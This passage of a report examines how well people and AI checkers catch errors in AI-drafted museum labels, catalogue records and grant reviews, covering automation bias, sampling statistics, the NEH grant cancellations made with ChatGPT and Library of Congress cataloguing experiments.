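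Some errors are harder to find because they leave no trace in the text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, makes this point about omissions. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but can find a controlling precedent that the model left out only by doing the research the tool was supposed to do. Similarly, every sentence in a museum label can be accurate even if the label leaves out how a looted object reached the museum.

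*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures for how well people find omissions. In the planted-error work by Biro and colleagues, reviewing doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of plain errors. In a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Shen and colleagues tested twelve radiologists on missing words, and they found between 42% and 92%, though a missing word is often noticeable because it breaks the sentence.

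Fox and colleagues also tested AI models as checkers and found them much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. They took accurate medical notes and made a flawed copy of each, with one fact removed, added or altered. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models scored the flawed copy lower than the original for 79% to 94% of the copies with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of those with a fact removed. Random guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or polling the model several times didn't fix this. The models did better when they had to list the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient and then look for each one in the note. The version of this method that caught the most flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

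Before reading the draft, a person can use the same method by writing down what a label or summary has to contain. The reporters at Bergens Tidende have such a list in their heads, which may be why they notice when the main point is missing.

### Automation bias

An AI draft can also lead a checker to the wrong answer through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

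| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers accepted many of the wrong suggestions. Experience made a difference of less than three percentage points when the suggestion was right and more than 25 when it was wrong. So a manager who watches checkers handle mostly correct drafts could easily conclude that a junior editor does the job as well as a curator. The experiment used a simulated system with a high error rate, so its percentages would not carry over to an actual hospital, let alone a museum.

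*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern from other studies. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and people defer more as the output gets harder to verify. Having the system give reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. The invented label for the miniature included such a reason, that the stippling was typical of Thomas Harle's Bristol workshop. This would have made the attribution look better supported to an editor who couldn't assess the stippling.

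Fluent prose may strengthen the bias further. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### Why better drafts can get worse checks

In the study by Biro and colleagues, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A good drafting tool will make fewer mistakes than that, but people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among annotators, who sort and label data. As targets became rarer, the annotators missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one condition with 10% targets, individual annotators missed more than half of them.

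One cause is that reviewers need more persuading that an item is wrong after a run of good ones, as when an editor has just approved fifty good labels in a row. Another is that reviewers who rarely find errors put less effort into checking, as Naito also argues.

A better model can therefore lower both p and d. Suppose a new model halves the error rate in the earlier example, from 10% to 5%, and the action rate stays at 0.9. If the expert still found 80% of the errors, 14 would remain instead of 28. If her detection rate fell to 0.6, 23 would remain, eliminating most of the benefit. If it fell below about 0.49, the museum would publish more errors than it did with the old model. Nobody has measured how far a curator's detection rate would fall, so this is only a possibility to watch for.

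Some of the decline would be sensible. In Lijo's model, the point at which further checking stops being worthwhile depends on how long errors take to find and what they cost, not on the quality of the drafts. With the same figures as before and 10% of drafts wrong, the checker spends about 12 minutes on each and finds 92% of the errors. With 1% wrong, the checker spends 50 seconds on each and finds 15%. Either way, between eight and nine of every 1,000 published texts contain an error, so the better model saves almost 200 hours of checking per 1,000 texts but doesn't make them more accurate. Readers start to see fewer mistakes only when the error rate in drafts drops below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile at all.

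An institution can lose time when its checker underestimates how many drafts are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, but the checker expects only 10 to be, spends 50 seconds on each draft, and finds 15% of the errors. The institution then publishes 85 texts with errors. It appears to save about 12 minutes per text, but it loses 33.5 minutes per text once the time spent dealing with published errors is counted. If the checker instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, the loss is only about 7 minutes per text. An institution that is unsure how good its tool is should therefore tell its checkers to expect the higher error rate.

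Lijo tested the effect of false confidence in a small experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate. When the instructions understated that rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may react less strongly, but the direction of the effect fits the other evidence, and a manager who tells staff that a new tool is highly accurate is giving them the same kind of instruction.

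### Adding a second checker

If one person misses so many errors, an obvious remedy is to add a second checker. If two people each find 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 84%, because the second finds 60% of the 40% that the first missed.

In a museum, though, both checkers may use the same database. Suppose they can't find 20 of the 100 errors this way, because the database is wrong or has no information on the point. Each checker finds 60 of the other 80 errors. Together they find 75, not 84. A third checker would bring the total to about 79, and even a hundred could not find more than 80. Any number of editors could have compared the miniature's label with the database and approved it, but one person who opened the paper file would have found the mistake.

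Combining checkers helps most when they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93, so the others found 22 of the 29 errors the best one had missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when an institution pools its checkers' findings.

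Several newsrooms already use a second model as a checker. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and another model checks each suggestion before a journalist sees it. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the checking model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms using the system. We can't tell much about its detection rate from that figure alone. If 20% of the suggestions were bad, the model could have rejected 80% of those and hardly any good ones. If 10% were bad, it could have rejected 80% of those and about a tenth of the good ones.

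The checking model also changes the journalist's job. In the second of these cases, roughly 2% of the suggestions reaching the journalist would be bad, instead of 10%. People miss more errors when errors are rarer and when a machine has already passed the material, so the human check may become weaker. The filter would probably still be worth having, since it removes four fifths of the bad suggestions at little cost.

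At Fjell-Ljom, the model checks the quotations in its own answers. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, describes asking a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The substance of the quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said them. Adding this check reduced the problem. That is encouraging for errors of this type, because quotations can be compared directly with the minutes.

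Institutions with several checkers also have to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of missing an error, independently of one another. If the institution changes a text only when most of them object, it will miss 65% of the errors, which is worse than using one checker alone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* similarly reports that pooling annotators' judgements usually reduced misses, but not in the condition where individuals missed more than half. If the institution instead looks into every objection, it will miss 22% of the errors, but it will also have to look into more good texts. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of the good texts, again independently, at least one of the three will object to about 14% of them.

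### When the checker is wrong

The formula counts only real errors, but experts sometimes object to text that is correct. A decision-maker who acts on such an objection can introduce an error.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, comparing their answers with solutions written by the leading physicists who supplied the problems. The evaluators first marked several answers from the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, as wrong, but when they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer proved right in every disputed case, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. Where Astra's answer had differed from the expert's original solution, the expert was usually the one who had made the mistake.

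Both sides can recompute the answer to a physics problem, but medical experts can disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written consultation notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, but no person reviewed their findings, so the true figure may be lower. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten outside clinicians agreed only modestly on whether an automated checker's warnings were genuine. With this much disagreement, a detection rate depends partly on which expert's judgment is treated as correct.

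In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 texts are wrong. If the expert also objects to 5% of the 900 good ones, she reports 80 real errors and 45 false alarms. A museum that acts on 90% of her objections will change or withhold about 40 good texts. Withholding a text leaves visitors without a label for a while. If the museum replaces right statements with wrong ones, it could create more errors than the 28 it failed to remove.

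If a better model brings the error rate down to 1% and the expert works as before, she will raise eight real errors and about 50 false alarms. A department head who checks a few dozen objections and finds six out of seven groundless will start to overrule them, and will act on a smaller share of the real errors too. The prevalence effect reduces this problem somewhat, since people raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare. But they do so by becoming more reluctant to object to anything, including real errors such as a label with the wrong painter's name.

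## Museums and cultural funders: who is asked to check

Before a department head can overrule a curator's objection, someone has to ask the curator to check the text. Whether a museum asks depends partly on the kind of text. Museums have long-standing routines for checking labels, but many have none for image descriptions, and nobody can check a chatbot's answer beforehand because it doesn't exist until a visitor asks a question.

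### A label, an image description and a chatbot answer

The table shows a plausible way for the museum with the portrait miniature to divide the work if it uses AI for all three, though museums will differ.

| | Wall label | Image description | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the object | The curator | The curator, though anyone can see part of it | The curator, who is somewhere else |
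| Who runs the tool | An editor | The digital team | The visitor, on software that an outside firm may have built |
| Who approves the text | The department head | Whoever releases the batch | Nobody, though somebody approved the launch |
| Can anyone check it first? | Yes | Yes, if enough people have time | No |

For *Generative AI in Art Museum Interpretation*, Wada (2026) interviewed eight staff members at three American museums. One of them, at the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco, edits curators' first drafts of labels for plain language and historical context, and has an AI model shorten those that exceed the word limit. Staff then revise the result and look for hallucinations. Because a curator wrote the original, the editor has something reliable to compare the short version with. The risk is that the model cuts a qualification the curator meant to keep. If "probably painted in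 Bristol" becomes "painted in Bristol", an editor who needs to lose forty words may welcome the cut, even though the curator wrote "probably" because the location is uncertain.

The same museum also tried AI as a checker, giving a model its rubric for good labels and a batch of labels to review. After a couple of attempts, staff found the model too literal to be much use.

A curator who knows an object may not read the language its description is translated into. Most of the San Francisco museum's audio tours exist only in English because it can't afford to produce them in several languages. An interviewee told Wada that AI translation and text-to-speech on the website cost about $10 a month. But a museum that can't pay translators will also struggle to pay people to check translations.

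An image description tells blind visitors what a picture shows and helps people find it in a search. Much of the description can be checked without an expert. Anyone on the staff can confirm that a miniature shows a man in a blue coat, but confirming that the coat is part of a captain's uniform takes someone who knows naval dress. The wording doesn't show which claim needs an expert, and blind visitors, who depend most on the description, can't compare it with the picture.

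Project SPOT, an AI tool for museum catalogues that its developers presented in January 2026, breaks this task into small pieces. The software picks out smaller objects within a photograph of an artefact and suggests catalogue data for them. In the miniature, these objects might be a sword hilt or a medal. Curators then accept, amend or reject each suggestion. A curator with the picture in view can judge one suggestion much faster than a paragraph of several claims that depend on each other. The developers have also studied how to mark the results on museum web pages, partly because of the EU's labelling rules.

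Few museums have taken these tools beyond small research pilots, so there is little evidence about how many errors curators would catch in a year of routine use. A high acceptance rate would not show how many they catch. A manager would learn more from their amendments, because people rarely amend something they haven't read.

### Checking a chatbot before anyone has asked it anything

Ask Dalí, at the Dalí Museum in St. Petersburg, Florida, lets visitors talk to an imitation of Salvador Dalí. According to Wada, its makers used recordings, interviews, writings and biographical material, and wrote instructions that make it imitate his eccentric way of speaking.

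No curator can approve each chatbot reply, because visitors expect answers within seconds and ask different questions. In the earlier formula for residual errors, the share of texts checked is therefore zero, so every wrong answer reaches a visitor, however good the museum's experts are. The museum can only make wrong answers rarer, and it must do most of this work before the chatbot opens to the public.

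The curator's work therefore moves to the source material and the tests. An error in the sources can reach every visitor who asks about that subject, so one correction can improve many answers. If nobody adds the curator's paper file on Anne Harle, the chatbot will very likely name Thomas as the painter of the miniature. An editor testing that question might pass the answer because it matches the database. The curator is valuable as a tester mainly because she knows which questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong.

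Tests also cover only the questions somebody thought of. In an invented example, staff test the kinds of question that make up 90% of what visitors will ask, and the chatbot gets 1% of them wrong. It gets 20% wrong among the other 10%, which are of kinds nobody tested. Its overall error rate is then 2.9%, nearly three times the rate in the tests, and more than two thirds of the wrong answers come from the untested kinds. A museum could find the untested kinds by having a curator read the questions visitors asked in the first weeks, which would be too late for those visitors but would help later ones.

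The tests that Wada's interviewees described mostly did not measure accuracy. Dream Tapestry, an installation at the Dalí Museum, turned visitors' descriptions of their dreams into pictures. Staff tested beforehand whether the image generator's filter would block inappropriate material, and reported no problems. This test suited the installation, since a picture of a dream can be offensive but hardly inaccurate. Staff at the MIT Museum said that research on DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with visitors about conspiracy theories, showed 29% or 30% of people shifting their beliefs. That figure measures persuasion, and a chatbot could score well on it while getting some of its facts wrong. The more persuasive the chatbot was, the more harm its mistakes would do.

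With Ask Dalí, it isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. A boast in Dalí's manner may imitate him well but be historically inaccurate. Museum staff told Wada that the aim was to reimagine the artist without replacing historical interpretation, so a curator testing it would have to decide whether to judge each answer as performance or as fact. Visitors have to make the same judgement. The museum tells them that the answers are AI-generated and points them to guides, tours and books for more. This is honest, but it leaves the checking to visitors, most of whom don't already know the answer.

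Outside firms helped build several of the Dalí Museum's installations, including this one. A curator who hears a wrong answer may therefore need both the museum's permission and the developer's help to correct it.

### What the policies ask of staff

The National Gallery of Art in Washington prohibits any unsupervised use of AI. Staff must review everything an AI tool produces before using it, and must disclose its use in texts for the public. These rules come from a ten-page circular of June 2024, which was still in force when the gallery's chief information officer, Robert Stein, presented the policy on 21 April 2026. His slides summarising it appear in the Museum Publishing Digital Interest Group's *Generative AI and Museum Publishing* (2026).

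Other people approve the tools and suppliers. Employees need a division head's agreement to access the gallery's approved AI systems. Both the division head and the chief information officer must consent before staff send the gallery's content to an outside company for AI processing or use AI-generated content from a supplier. A chief information officer is well placed to judge whether a supplier will keep data safe, but can't be expected to identify the painter of a miniature.

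The policy addresses this with another rule, which requires staff to follow all existing review and approval procedures whether or not they used AI. If a curator had to check a label before, a curator still has to. The rule helps less with texts that nobody previously had time to write, such as descriptions of three hundred neglected objects, because no procedure existed for them. The only check certain to happen on those texts is the user's own, and the rules on Stein's slides don't require the user to know the subject.

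On a plain reading, the ban on unsupervised use also excludes a chatbot that answers visitors directly. Stein asked the audience when the gallery should relax the ban, with options ranging from no unsupervised AI at all to pursuing scale quickly. His slides listed three ways to reduce the risk: limiting the questions users can ask, adding warnings, and using AI-generated content without displaying it. The third could mean descriptions that help a search engine but that nobody reads. A mistake in one might keep someone from finding the miniature, but nobody would read that Thomas Harle painted it.

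The Denver Art Museum has given the subject to a committee. It has also run one small experiment, in which it put an AI-generated image on the label for an ornamental collar made in Tibet in the late 1800s. The image showed a Buddhist statue of the kind that might have worn the collar, and a caption stated that ChatGPT had generated the image in March 2025. The museum removed it after visitors objected to the use of AI, according to Westword's *The Denver Art Museum Displayed an AI-Generated Label, Then Took It Down*.

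A spokeswoman said staff had searched for a photograph of a Tibetan example and found none they could use. Many of the available pictures showed similar collars on people from China or other Asian countries, and the museum did not want to misrepresent Tibetan culture. Without a reference photograph, however, anyone checking the generated picture had to know from memory what such a statue would look like. Museums are most tempted to generate an image or a sentence to fill gaps in their records, but those gaps also make the result difficult to verify.

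The museum's leaders run the committee, which includes people from curatorial, interpretation, education, ethics, operations and information systems. It had made no decisions about future use when Westword reported on it, though the spokeswoman said that curators would guide any further AI illustrations. San Francisco has a similar body, whose charter covers policy, evaluation of tools, ethical review of purchases and staff training. Such committees give curators a say in which tools to buy, which Mintzberg's account suggests they could otherwise lose. But a committee meets too seldom to check individual texts. It could decide that the museum will not generate pictures of sacred objects, or that a named curator must approve every generated picture, but somebody else would have to carry out those decisions.

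### An exhibition curated by ChatGPT

Staff at the Nasher Museum of Art at Duke University, in North Carolina, let ChatGPT choose the theme, objects and layout of an exhibition and write the labels, then showed visitors some of its mistakes. The exhibition ran from September 2023 to February 2024, and *Act As If You Are a Curator* (Dickey, 2024) describes how the museum made it.

Duke professor Mark Olson and a group of students copied the public catalogue data for about 14,000 objects. A model converted the text into numbers that recorded how closely its terms were related, and the students connected the resulting database to ChatGPT so that it could draw on the museum's records as well as its general training. The system used only text, not images of the objects. The preparation took a few months, and the curators then spent a few weeks writing prompts.

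Asked which themes would most appeal to visitors at a university museum, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested utopia, dystopia, dreams and the subconscious. It called the exhibition *Dreams of Tomorrow* and chose 21 objects. Many of the choices are easy to explain from the catalogue. Leonid Lamm's drawing *Dream* and Nicholas Monro's *Cosmic Consciousness*, for instance, have the themes in their titles. Dickey found the selection eclectic but surprisingly coherent, and the arrangement made visual sense even though the model had no images to work from. She also warns that people who are told a group of objects has something in common will tend to see it.

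The labels were worse. ChatGPT included three Mayan sculptures for no apparent reason and titled them "Utopia", "Dystopia" and "Consciousness". Elsewhere it renamed works, gave the wrong materials or techniques, and attached unrelated information from its general training to objects. It also wrote in a vague, admiring style, with phrases such as "intricate brushwork" that could describe almost any painting.

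Staff left the faulty labels on the wall and added annotations below the worst of them, correcting the errors and suggesting their causes, including weaknesses in the museum's own catalogue data. The people who knew the collection wrote the prompts, checked the output and decided what to display, so they didn't have to pass their findings on to someone else. They could also publish mistakes because the mistakes were the subject of the exhibition. An ordinary museum that needs hundreds of labels within days has neither advantage.

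The museum used ChatGPT 3.5, and current models would make far fewer of these errors. They can also process images, which would help with errors such as a wrong material or a title that obviously doesn't match the sculpture.

### What visitors want to know

The Nasher told its visitors exactly what the AI had done, and many museum-goers want such disclosure to be normal. NEMO, the Network of European Museum Organisations, has summarised American research that drew on the 2025 edition of a yearly survey of museum visitors and put further questions to more than 2,000 adults. More than 70% of respondents did not want museums to use AI to write exhibition text. Only 9% were comfortable with museums using it whenever they wished, including in exhibitions. Nearly half wanted to be told every time a museum used AI to generate content, and another 36% thought disclosure particularly important in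 exhibitions and interpretive material.

Respondents were more relaxed about AI drafting emails or website text. Being relaxed about website text is risky, because a museum is likely to publish thousands of object descriptions online that no curator has had time to read. Exhibition labels, by contrast, usually go through several people before they are displayed.

Some respondents worried about accuracy, and others about museum jobs or the loss of human creativity and expertise. Disclosing the use of AI only partly addresses these concerns. The Denver museum clearly stated that ChatGPT had made its illustration, but visitors still objected. Readers who see a notice that a text is AI-generated also can't tell whether a curator checked it. Naming the person who checked the text would be more informative for readers worried about accuracy.

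### The humanities grants

In the museums above, people who knew the collections were usually involved in some way. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and public programmes, two outsiders used ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose grants to cancel, overriding both the agency's staff and its acting head. The decision concerned funding rather than publication, but as in the museums, an AI system wrote a short text about each project and somebody acted on it.

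In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Normally, a panel of outside reviewers assesses an application, the agency's staff make a recommendation, and a council that includes 26 private citizens with a record in the humanities reviews it before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time because they trusted the earlier reviews. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chair had formal authority and the reviewers had most of the real authority.

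In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. Leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities had staff rate each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by its connection to these subjects. The ratings concerned subject matter and did not draw on the staff's knowledge of whether a project was sound or important.

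The ratings went to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

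Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox gave no definition of DEI and testified that he was unsure how the model understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also flagged a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, with the explanation that it promoted inclusivity in digitisation. McMahon suspects that the model inferred what Fox wanted from his repeated requests. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain many of the answers. The question included "at all" and did not define DEI, so a model could find some connection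 in almost any project about people, and the 120-character limit left little room to explain how weak the connection was. The staff, by contrast, had been able to choose between four ratings.

Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to select grants for termination. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, received these lists without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in them, but he noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the reason given for cancelling it showed no DEI component, but conceded that the decision was Fox's. Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

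The day before, Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. The letters ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. About 40 grants from the Biden years remained in place.

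In this case, someone with relevant knowledge checked the AI's output, found errors and reported them in writing before the decision took effect. Catching more errors would have changed little. Fox and Cavanaugh were also probably not trying to classify the grants accurately. McDonald's successor, Adam Wolfson, testified that they had made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it related to DEI. If so, they might have responded to a correct "no" from ChatGPT by looking for another reason.

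The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, and that McDonald had made the final decision. McDonald testified that he had, but he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. The government's lawyers also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

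The public might never have learned about ChatGPT's part in the decision without the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI or identified who had applied which criteria. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

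The ruling does not establish that an agency must have experts check what an AI system writes. McMahon held that selecting grants by viewpoint was unlawful whether or not ChatGPT had classified them correctly. The plaintiffs' claim closest to the question of expert review was that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. She did not decide that claim, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear it.

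The higher courts have not settled the matter either. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a related case, brought by researchers at the University of California. For now, $59 million in grants from the NEH and the National Science Foundation will continue, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. The government had argued that it may favour particular viewpoints when it acts as a patron. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that the order leaves only a preliminary injunction in place and that appeals courts elsewhere have taken different views. The appeals court in the California case also held that grantees without a free-speech claim had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government.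 Scholars who object only that no qualified person read their application might have to start there.

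## Archives and libraries: checking a sample when there are too many records

One qualified reader, spending an hour on each, could have read the applications for all 1,400 cancelled humanities grants in under a year. Archives and libraries have far more records to check. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has an AI system that generates tags and topics for about 2 million digital records. A person who spent one minute on each record would need almost twenty years to check them. The British Cabinet Office had about 12 million old documents to sort and estimates that a reviewer can read at most 200,000 a year, so one reviewer would need at least sixty years.

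Some professional guidance, such as the Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, still requires archivists to review every AI-drafted description and treat it as a suggestion. That is feasible for a few hundred descriptions, but with two million, an archive would have to give each one a few seconds or leave most of them unpublished. Alternatively, the expert can decide what counts as an error and how many are acceptable, then check a sample carefully enough to learn whether the batch meets that standard.

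### What a clean sample shows

If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen records from a large collection and finds no errors, the archive can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records contain errors the expert would notice. If 1% of the records did contain such errors, the probability of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and at higher error rates it would be lower still. Even after a clean sample, a collection of 100,000 could contain almost 1,000 records with such errors.

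If the checker finds only half the errors, a collection with 1% of its records wrong will appear to have 0.5% wrong, and the archive needs to check about 600 records without finding an error to get the same assurance. In general, to rule out an error rate r with a detection rate d, it needs to check roughly 3/(r·d) records without finding an error.

| Records checked, no errors found | Error rate ruled out if the checker finds every error | Error rate ruled out if the checker finds half |
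|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1% |

Checking a larger sample does not reveal errors that the checker cannot detect, such as a wrong painter's name that matches the database.

The size of the collection hardly affects how many items need checking, as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a percentage is a poor guide. *Using AI to manage the digital heap* (2025), guidance for British government departments, suggests checking 10% of a collection, or 1,000 random items if the collection is very large. In a collection of 500, 10% is only 50 items, and even if all 50 are right, 27 of the 500 could still be wrong.

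A sample of 1,000 gives much better evidence, but checkers will probably find some errors in it. If they find eight, the measured rate is 0.8%, but this doesn't establish that the collection meets a limit of 1%, because a collection with a true rate of 1% would produce eight or fewer errors about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, they can accept no more than four errors.

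Testing repeatedly until a sample passes also weakens the evidence. A tool with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of producing no errors in a sample of 300 records. If a team adjusts the tool ten times without improving it and draws a new sample each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

### Errors that a random sample misses

In an invented example, a county archive has 100,000 AI-drafted catalogue records, and 500 of them describe the papers of Bengali-speaking families. The AI gets half of these 500 wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is 0.25%, so a random sample of 300 records has a 47% chance of containing no errors. It has a 22% chance of containing none of the records about the Bengali-speaking families. The archive could easily approve the whole batch even though half of the records about these families' papers are wrong.

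Stratified sampling divides the records into groups, such as languages, periods or donors, and draws a random sample from each. If half the Bengali records are wrong, a sample of ten has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing no errors. Sampling ten records from each of twenty groups would take only 200 checks. That is enough to find groups with very high error rates, but ruling out an error rate of 5% in every group would take about 60 records from each, or 1,200 in all.

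The archive also has to set an error limit for each group. If the checkers found five errors among the ten Bengali records and none in the other 190, weighting each group by its size would correctly give an estimated overall error rate of 0.25%. A manager who saw only that figure would approve the batch. A subject expert has to choose the groups, because the choice requires knowing, for example, that one series is in a difficult dialect or that a district changed its name in 1947.

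At American University Library (2025), staff review the title, description and subject of every AI-drafted record. For other fields, they check a representative sample and entries selected using the AI's confidence scores. Checking the least confident entries first should find more errors per hour if the scores are reliable, but staff can't infer the error rate among the remaining entries from the rate among these.

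Archives should also sample what their tools discard. In *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), John Sheridan of The National Archives in the UK describes good AI workflows as a series of sieves, with simple filters first, then more sophisticated models, and finally experts. If each of three sieves keeps 98% of the important records that reach it, about 6% of the important records are lost before an expert sees them, and archivists can't detect the loss by sampling only what remains.

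### Deciding what counts as an error

An error rate means little unless the archive says what unit it counts. If software transcribes 99% of handwritten words correctly, a 300-word page contains three mistakes on average. If the mistakes fall at random, about 95% of pages contain at least one, so the archive could truthfully report an error rate of 1% of words or 95% of pages.

Subject headings are harder to judge. Many libraries use the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a list of standard phrases that groups books on the same topic in a search. *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared the records for 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued. The libraries agreed on the underlying topic for 93.3% of the works but often chose different headings for it. A model's heading that differs from a cataloguer's may therefore be wrong or reasonable, but an exact-match test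 counts both as errors.

### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library of Congress requires 95% accuracy before it will let AI catalogue books without human review. Since 2022 its experimental unit, LC Labs, has worked with cataloguers and outside contractors to see how close AI can get to that standard. A large backlog of e-books prompted the project, which had an initial budget of $250,000 (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026, *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books*).

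In the first phase, the team tested about five models on e-books that already had catalogue records, so it could compare the output with cataloguers' work. It had about 20,000 books and records available, including legal reports, open-access books and books that publishers submit before publication. *How AI Will Transform Library Cataloging* (2025), by the library software company LibLime, reports that only the library's own control numbers passed the 95% threshold. For subject headings, the indexing tool Annif scored 35% and language models scored 26%.

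The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, was harder because models had to produce complete records from whole books, as the Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* explains. The team mainly used models from the French company Mistral, which most consistently returned output in a usable format. It trained one on 1,570 records and tested it on 400 others. The trained versions did best in every field and were around 80% accurate for most fields, but less accurate for subjects. Summarising both phases, the Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* gives accuracy of about 85% for identifiers, authors and titles, and 50% or less for subject headings, genres and dates.

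Some of these scores may be too high, for two reasons the team raised. Many books print the library's own cataloguing data on the copyright page, where a model can copy it, and the models may have processed the test books' catalogue records during training. The subject scores, however, may be too harsh, because human cataloguers often agree on subjects less than half the time, as the team notes.

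The second phase covered twelve fields. Even if each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 54% of records would be entirely correct.

Before these experiments, experienced cataloguers reviewed their own records, and only trainees had theirs checked by a supervisor. The prototypes also left the decision with the cataloguer, who could accept or reject each suggestion. They displayed a suggested heading or name, close matches from the library's official lists, and records for similar books. The cataloguers who volunteered to test the prototypes were enthusiastic about using AI this way and found the links to the official lists valuable.

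They were less happy with many of the headings. Expert reviewers rated suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and left about 250 comments on the wrong ones. Often the parts of a heading were in the wrong order, a place was missing, or the heading named only some of the places in the book. A sample record for Anikó Imre's *TV Socialism* has "Television broadcasting", then "History", "20th century" and "Europe, Eastern", but the place should come before "History". A reader would understand the heading, but it would separate the book from others on the same subject.

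*Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (Saccucci and Potter, 2025), presented in August 2025, shows the same divide, with accuracy of up to 99% for titles and authors but below 50% for subjects and genres. Overall performance still did not reach 95%. For the third phase, the Library of Congress planned to try three AI approaches on material closer to cataloguers' everyday work. Newer models would probably score higher, but they can't remove the disagreement among the cataloguers who wrote the reference records.

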